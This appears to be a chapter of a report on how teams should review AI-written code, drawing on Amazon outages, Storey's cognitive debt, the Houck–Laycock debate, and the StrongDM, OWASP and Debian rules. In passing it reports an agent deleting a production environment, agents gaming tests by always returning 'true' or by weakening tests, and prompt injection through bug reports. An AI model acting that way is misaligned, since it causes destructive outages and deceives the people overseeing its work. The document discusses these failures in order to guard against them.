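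The best-documented dispute concerns Amazon, whose retail site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the *Financial Times* saw two versions of an internal document about the problem. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but someone deleted that line before the meeting the document was written for.

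Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also calls the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems had allowed one user's error to have too wide an effect. Both descriptions can be true if the advice led to the error and a missing safeguard widened its effect. The claim that AI-written changes contributed to other outages is based on the deleted line, which Amazon disputes.

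Afterwards, the executive in charge told staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to releases affecting the most important parts of the shop. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon denies adopting a stricter rule, described in some reports, that would require a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Extra checks on critical systems seem the better response because they could also have stopped the mistake that came from the wiki, which a rule about AI-written code would not have covered.

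The cause of an earlier outage at Amazon's cloud business is also disputed. The Decoder describes reports that an AI agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which took down a tool for tracking costs. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Under either account, the agent couldn't have caused the outage without permission to delete the environment.

AI may have contributed to some of the November 2026 outages by finding security flaws faster than organizations could safely fix them. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched patches to failures at several banks and the National Security Agency. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes similar claims from anonymous sources without verifying them, and administration officials say the outages were unconnected. There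 is clearer evidence that the work increased, since Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. These reports concern flaws that AI found and don't establish whether AI wrote the patches.

Staged rollout is awkward for security patches because users still waiting for the patch remain vulnerable, and attackers can study it to find the flaw. Even so, releasing the patch to a few machines an hour early would catch one that breaks the system outright, and an hour is a short delay unless an attack is already under way.

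### Using audit findings to improve earlier checks

When an audit finds a fault, the team should ask which earlier check could have caught it with the least effort. That might be a property-based test for a lost penny, or a test or a new instruction to the AI reviewer for a violation of the refund policy. If the fault came from an auto-approved change, the team should look at the record of that whole group of changes. Adding a human step takes the most effort. Ten more minutes on each of the example team's 40 weekly changes would take 6.7 hours a week, which is hard to justify for a minor fault that turns up once a year.

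Audits also let a team estimate the detection rate of its earlier reviews. In a 13-week quarter, the example team's reviewers catch about 31 faults in 520 changes. Suppose 130 audits find three more. If the auditor catches 60% of faults, about 3.8% of released changes are faulty, which amounts to about 20 escaped faults. The reviewers therefore caught 31 of about 51, or roughly 61%. Because this estimate is based on only three audit findings, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 88%, though a year of audits would narrow the range.

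Dodge later devised a plan for goods that come off a production line continuously, and it would suit auto-approved changes well. Inspectors check every item until a set number in a row have no defects. They then check only a random fraction, and go back to checking everything as soon as they find a defect.

Suppose the example team produces 80 changes a week, reads the riskier 40, and applies this plan to the other 40 before they merge. Reviewers read every change until 30 in a row are clean, then read one in ten. If they find faults in 1.4% of these changes, the rate expected in the safer half under a score like Meta's, they will read about 14% of them in the long run, which takes six hours a week. If the agents get worse and reviewers find faults in 6%, they will have to read about 42%, which takes 17 hours. The team has only ten hours to spare, so it would have to slow the agents down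 until it had fixed the cause.

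## Deciding what people must still read and understand

A team can keep its fault rate low with automated checks and audits and still lose track of how its software works. When people wrote all the code, each of the example team's 40 weekly changes had an author who understood it and a reviewer who had read it. If agents write 400 changes a week and people read 50, the team reads slightly more than it used to, but 350 changes a week go into the product unread, or 4,550 in a 13-week quarter.

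Reading code also taught people about it, and a machine can't do that learning for them.

### Cognitive debt and intent debt

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team in Storey's entrepreneurship course that shipped features quickly until week eight, when simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey went through it with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

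Engineers use "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that make it harder to change later. Storey adds two other kinds of debt. Cognitive debt is the erosion of a team's shared understanding of how its system works. Intent debt is a lack of written goals, constraints and reasons, so that neither people nor agents can find out what the system is for or why it was built the way it was.

The discount code that expired at midnight in London is an example of intent debt, because nobody had recorded which time zone applied. If the refund page used the same expiry function and nobody on the team knew, that would be cognitive debt, and a developer who fixed the discount code might break refunds.

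No single person has to understand everything, and developers have always used libraries and copied code that they only half understood. Storey worries about how fast the gaps in understanding can now grow. Writing code, even badly, forces a developer to form some picture of how it works, but accepting an agent's code does not. Agents can also tidy code and add tests, so the code may improve while the team understands less of it. Storey (2026), in the blog post that brought the term into wide use, called this a "silent loss of shared theory" because it doesn't show up as failed builds.

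Storey's remedies include walkthroughs in which developers explain code they didn't write, and short records of what the team decided and why. She is wary of having AI write all the documentation, since a team could then have excellent explanations that nobody has thought through. *Cognitive Tours* (2026) describes a prototype she built for guided tours of a codebase, in which AI suggests stops and flags outdated ones but people decide what matters.

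Storey acknowledges that some engineers think this understanding is often unnecessary, since managers have always had to trust work they couldn't follow in detail. But a manager can't ask an agent months later for reasons that nobody saved.

### Houck and Laycock on where a team should learn

Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, worries that companies will automate review because they think its only purpose is to find defects. Houck, who works for the engineering analytics company DX, considers shared understanding the most valuable thing review produces. Review teaches junior developers to think like experienced ones and spreads knowledge of the architecture.

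He wants AI to handle routine checks and point out risky changes so that people don't have to read everything. His earlier research found that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review. He also blames teams for part of their burden. In a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers, only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of their changes. He notes that the team behind Meta's RADAR, which merges low-risk changes without a human reader, accepts that knowledge transfer could suffer as automation expands.

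Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, argued with Houck on a panel and then replied to him in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026). She shares his worry about lost understanding but asks why a team would wait until the code is finished to deal with it. In her view, a developer learns more from sitting beside a colleague who is working through a problem than from reading the solution afterwards. She says a team that wants to compare designs should do so at a whiteboard before anyone instructs an agent, and can then turn the important constraints into automatic checks.

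Laycock would keep human review for exceptions: fundamental changes to the architecture, sensitive security boundaries, changes that could do widespread damage, unfamiliar parts of critical systems, and anything the team isn't confident about. She rejects replacing the human reviewer with an AI agent, which she calls "automating the ceremony". She writes that engineers need to understand "systems, not diffs".

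Both would automate the routine checks and have people read the risky changes. They disagree about whether people who don't read the rest will still understand the system well enough to design it, repair it when it fails and judge an agent's work.

Laycock has the better case on design, because a discussion can still change the plan, whereas a reviewer who objects to a finished change is asking for a rewrite. Her approach is weakest on repair, because whoever repairs a system needs to know how it actually works, and design sessions teach people how it is supposed to work. For example, people might settle in a session that gift card balances are in pence, but they wouldn't learn there that an agent had used pounds on the checkout page.

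Agents also make decisions that no plan anticipated. Jain (2026), in *How to Kill the Code Review*, points out that developers talk to an agent during a task because the specification left questions open. He recommends saving the developer's answers with the change, which would reduce intent debt with little extra work. Jain's company sells a tool for checking AI-written code, but he too advises against ending review immediately.

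Laycock's alternative also takes time. Two one-hour design sessions a week would take the example team's five developers ten hours in total, as much as reading ten changes. The sessions may be a better use of those hours, but someone has to schedule them. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 44% of respondents said code authors now discuss design with them in advance less than they did before AI, and 20% disagreed. Teams that cut back on review shouldn't assume these conversations will happen earlier instead.

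### What people learn from reading changes

Ordinary review may not spread as much knowledge as Houck hopes. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) studied about 500 pull requests that one team had merged over six weeks. Exactly one person had reviewed 92% of them and nobody had reviewed another 6%, so for most changes, review gave only one colleague a reason to look at the code.

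The reviewers didn't share the same standards either. Only half of them had ever raised the architecture rule that came up most often. People and review bots together had mentioned 29% of the roughly 700 problems that the checks found. The omissions seemed to do little harm. Of the 345 unmentioned problems that Claude could trace, 20 were on lines that a later fix touched, compared with about 17 expected by chance. These results come from one team, with at most six weeks of follow-up, and an AI did the classifying. They also can't show the slow damage a poor design can do.

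In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, the PyTorch developer ezyang treats code review as a way for people to find and resolve their disagreements. When an agent adds needless error handling, ezyang could have another agent remove it, but comments because the human author didn't recognize it as needless. Once ezyang and the author agree, the author can have the agent correct such things before anyone else sees the change. On this view, a team should read enough to discover where its members disagree, and can read less as they come to agree.

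In the *Level Up!* survey, 62% of respondents said reviewing felt less like mentoring than it did before AI, while 19% disagreed. They were more evenly split on whether reviewing had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing.

### Evidence that delegating weakens understanding

The most direct evidence comes from a controlled study by Alakmeh and colleagues, summarized in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026). Participants who let AI steer their work could complete the programming tasks, but they were significantly worse at explaining what they had done and applying it elsewhere. Completing a task is therefore poor evidence that someone understands the work.

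The result is about individuals doing particular tasks. It doesn't establish whether an experienced developer who delegates for a year loses the ability to program, or whether a team can make up for what one member doesn't know. If participants chose how much to rely on AI, the less able ones may have relied on it more.

Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave on "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They found it raised people's confidence even when the AI was wrong. If the same is true of programming, developers will be poor judges of how much they still understand, so a manager can't find out just by asking them.

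There are many reports of skill loss at work, but they are weak evidence. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, of which 58 were articles by practitioners and 11 came from companies or vendors. Several sources describe developers who avoid code they no longer trust, or who can add features but struggle to debug older functions. The reviewers didn't count how often each complaint occurred. The number of articles peaked the month after Storey's post, and many were responses to it, so the 76 sources are not independent observations.

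One article in the review estimates that a ten-minute repair becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. If that is roughly right, a team can estimate when it pays to read code just to stay familiar with it. Suppose a component gets eight changes a week and each takes an hour to read, at $100 an hour, for a weekly cost of $800. If an outage costs $5,000 an hour, the extra three hours and 50 minutes cost about $19,000, so the reading pays for itself if it prevents one such delay every 24 weeks. If the component were an internal dashboard whose outages cost $100 an hour, the reading would have to prevent about two such delays a week. Even when outages cost $5,000 an hour, a monthly walkthrough might give people the same knowledge for less money.

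### Rules that forbid review and rules that require it

StrongDM, a security infrastructure company, has gone furthest in giving up human code review. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out the rules of the company's AI team, which forbid people to write or review code. McCarthy, the company's co-founder, says the team found early on that ordinary tests were not enough, because an agent could pass a narrow test by always returning "true".

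The team now writes scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often stores them outside the codebase, where the coding agent can't rewrite them. A language model estimates the share of runs that would satisfy the user. The agents also built working imitations of services such as Slack and Jira, so the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to try on the real services. According to StrongDM, people concentrate on specifying what they want and correcting the system as a whole.

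This approach records intent in writing and accepts that nobody will know the code. The best argument for it is that a team may not need to understand code it can easily replace, as long as the scenarios describe everything that matters. They almost certainly won't, and replacing a program doesn't repair records the old version corrupted. McCarthy gives no fault or incident rates. He suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI. For a team of five, that is at least $25,000 per five-day week, which would buy 250 hours of review at $100 an hour, although the AI spending covers writing the code as well as checking it.

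A fault in StrongDM's products could expose its customers, who have no say in whether anyone reads the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the approach reverses how people assign responsibility for software and that existing regulation isn't ready for it.

OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, takes the opposite position. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* tells teams to give every AI-written change a human owner and never to deploy one that no person has reviewed and approved. The developer must have read and understood the change to approve it, and an AI reviewer's approval can't replace the developer's. OWASP is concerned with attackers as well as mistakes. An attacker can hide instructions in a bug report or a web page, and an AI agent that reads them may follow them with all of the developer's permissions.

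Debian, a free operating system that volunteers maintain, voted on eight proposals about AI in August 2026. Debian's *General Resolution* records that the winner, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", beat "none of the above" by 281 votes to 126. The winning proposal neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Contributors have to understand, review and test what they submit, and they remain responsible for it. Debian encourages them to disclose AI use but doesn't require it. The project has long relied on the judgement of individual contributors, so if one of them uploads something without understanding it, there may be nobody who understands it.

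Neither OWASP nor Debian clearly requires review by a second person, although people sometimes cite both as requiring human review of every pull request. A developer who carefully reads her own agent's work could satisfy both. Defra, the UK's environment department, calls human review of AI-written code essential and explicitly requires a second reviewer for security-critical code.

OWASP's rule limits a team's output to what its people can read. That is reasonable for a password system but hard to justify for every change to an internal report. StrongDM's rule removes the limit, but then nobody reads even the changes that could do the most harm. A company can apply different rules to different software.

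### Which changes need a reader

Before relying on a risk score, a team can ask four questions about each change. If the answer to any of them is yes, a person reads the change.

| Question | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Does it alter how parts of the system fit together? | Agrees the design first, then has someone from that discussion read the code |
| Does it touch a security boundary? | Has two people read it, including one who knows the security rules |
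| Could its effects outlast a rollback? | Reads it before merging, even if it is tiny |
| Is it in code that fewer than two people can explain? | Has someone who is learning that code read it with whoever knows it best |

Besides logins and permissions, the security question covers items on OWASP's list such as the instruction files that steer an agent, the scripts that build and release the software, and any test that an agent has deleted or weakened. These edits are often short and look routine. Agents also tend to change files unrelated to the task, so an automatic check should apply the questions to every file in a change rather than rely on the change's description.

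The last question catches changes that a risk score may miss, because code can be safe to change now even if nobody will be able to repair it later. The question may send people to read old, dull components, but if a component is unimportant, the team can record that it would rather replace it than repair it, and stop asking. *Refinement Code Review* argues that code nobody will ever look at again mostly doesn't need review, with security as the obvious exception.

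Much of what reviewers now check by eye could be checked automatically. Jain suggests searching the last 1,000 review comments for recurring complaints and turning those into automatic checks. Cate's results suggest that the team should first agree on which of these complaints reflect its actual rules.

### Who answers for the rest

The simplest rule is to hold the developer who ran the agent responsible for its changes. This works if she has read them herself, as Debian expects. If she ran 30 agents overnight, nobody can judge the quality of the changes from her name on them.

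A better arrangement is to give each component an owner and a deputy. The owner is responsible for the conditions under which changes merge unread and for repairing the component when one of those changes fails. This is fair only if the owner can tighten the conditions and pause the agents. A manager who sets an output target and refuses to let anyone slow the work should be responsible for the result. For automated work that affects many packages, Debian similarly requires prior discussion and a person who stays accountable.

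The log should also record when no person has read a change, along with which checks the change passed, which model wrote it and who owns the component. If the owner had to click "approve" on 350 unread changes a week, the log would falsely show that someone had read them.

Some teams use a comprehension gate, which stops a developer from merging a change until she can explain it. Tavantzis and colleagues mention a version in which an agent quizzes her first. The quiz suits changes that a person must read, but she could get another agent to answer it, so a colleague should occasionally ask the questions in person.

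### Testing whether the team can still explain and repair its software

One article in Tavantzis and colleagues' review proposes a quarterly audit to check whether two engineers can explain each of the files that change most and that AI largely wrote. This is a good start, but a developer can talk convincingly about code she couldn't fix. A fuller test has three parts, which two people who don't own the component complete separately.

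Each person first explains from memory what the component does, what depends on it and why the team built it that way. The tester then describes a small change, and the person predicts its effect before anyone runs it. Storey regards surprising results as a reliable sign of cognitive debt. Finally, the tester plants a fault in a copy of the system and gives the person a fixed time to find and repair it without AI. The limit should reflect how long the shop could manage without the component, perhaps an hour for payments and a day for a sales report.

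Because developers may object that they would never repair anything without AI, the team should also run a second repair with an agent's help. Someone who passes only with help may be able to restore the service on most days, but she would struggle if the AI provider were also down or the agent were confidently wrong about the cause. That may be acceptable for the dashboard, but at least two people should pass unaided for payments. If each person is away one week in ten, independently of the other, a component that only one person understands has nobody to repair it for about five weeks a year. If two people understand it, that falls to about half a week.

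When people fail the test, the team can use their answers to decide what to do. If they can follow the code but can't explain why it works that way, the team should ask whoever remembers and write down the reason. If they can't follow the code, they need a walkthrough, or they could have an agent rebuild the feature while they make the design decisions, which Storey suggests now takes little enough effort to consider. Until two people pass, someone should read every change to an important component before it merges. The test is a practical proposal without experimental support, so a team should also track whether real repairs are taking longer.

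Testing five components a quarter, with two people spending two hours on each and an hour to prepare it, takes 25 hours, or about two a week. Suppose the example team also spends ten hours a week on design sessions and ten on audits. That leaves 28 of its 50 hours for reading. If one change in five needs a reader, at an average of an hour each, the team can handle

28 ÷ 0.2 = 140 changes a week

which is three and a half times its original output. This assumes that the automated checks are good enough for the 112 changes that nobody reads. At 400 changes a week, the required reading alone would take 80 hours, so the team would have to slow its agents or let its own rules lapse.
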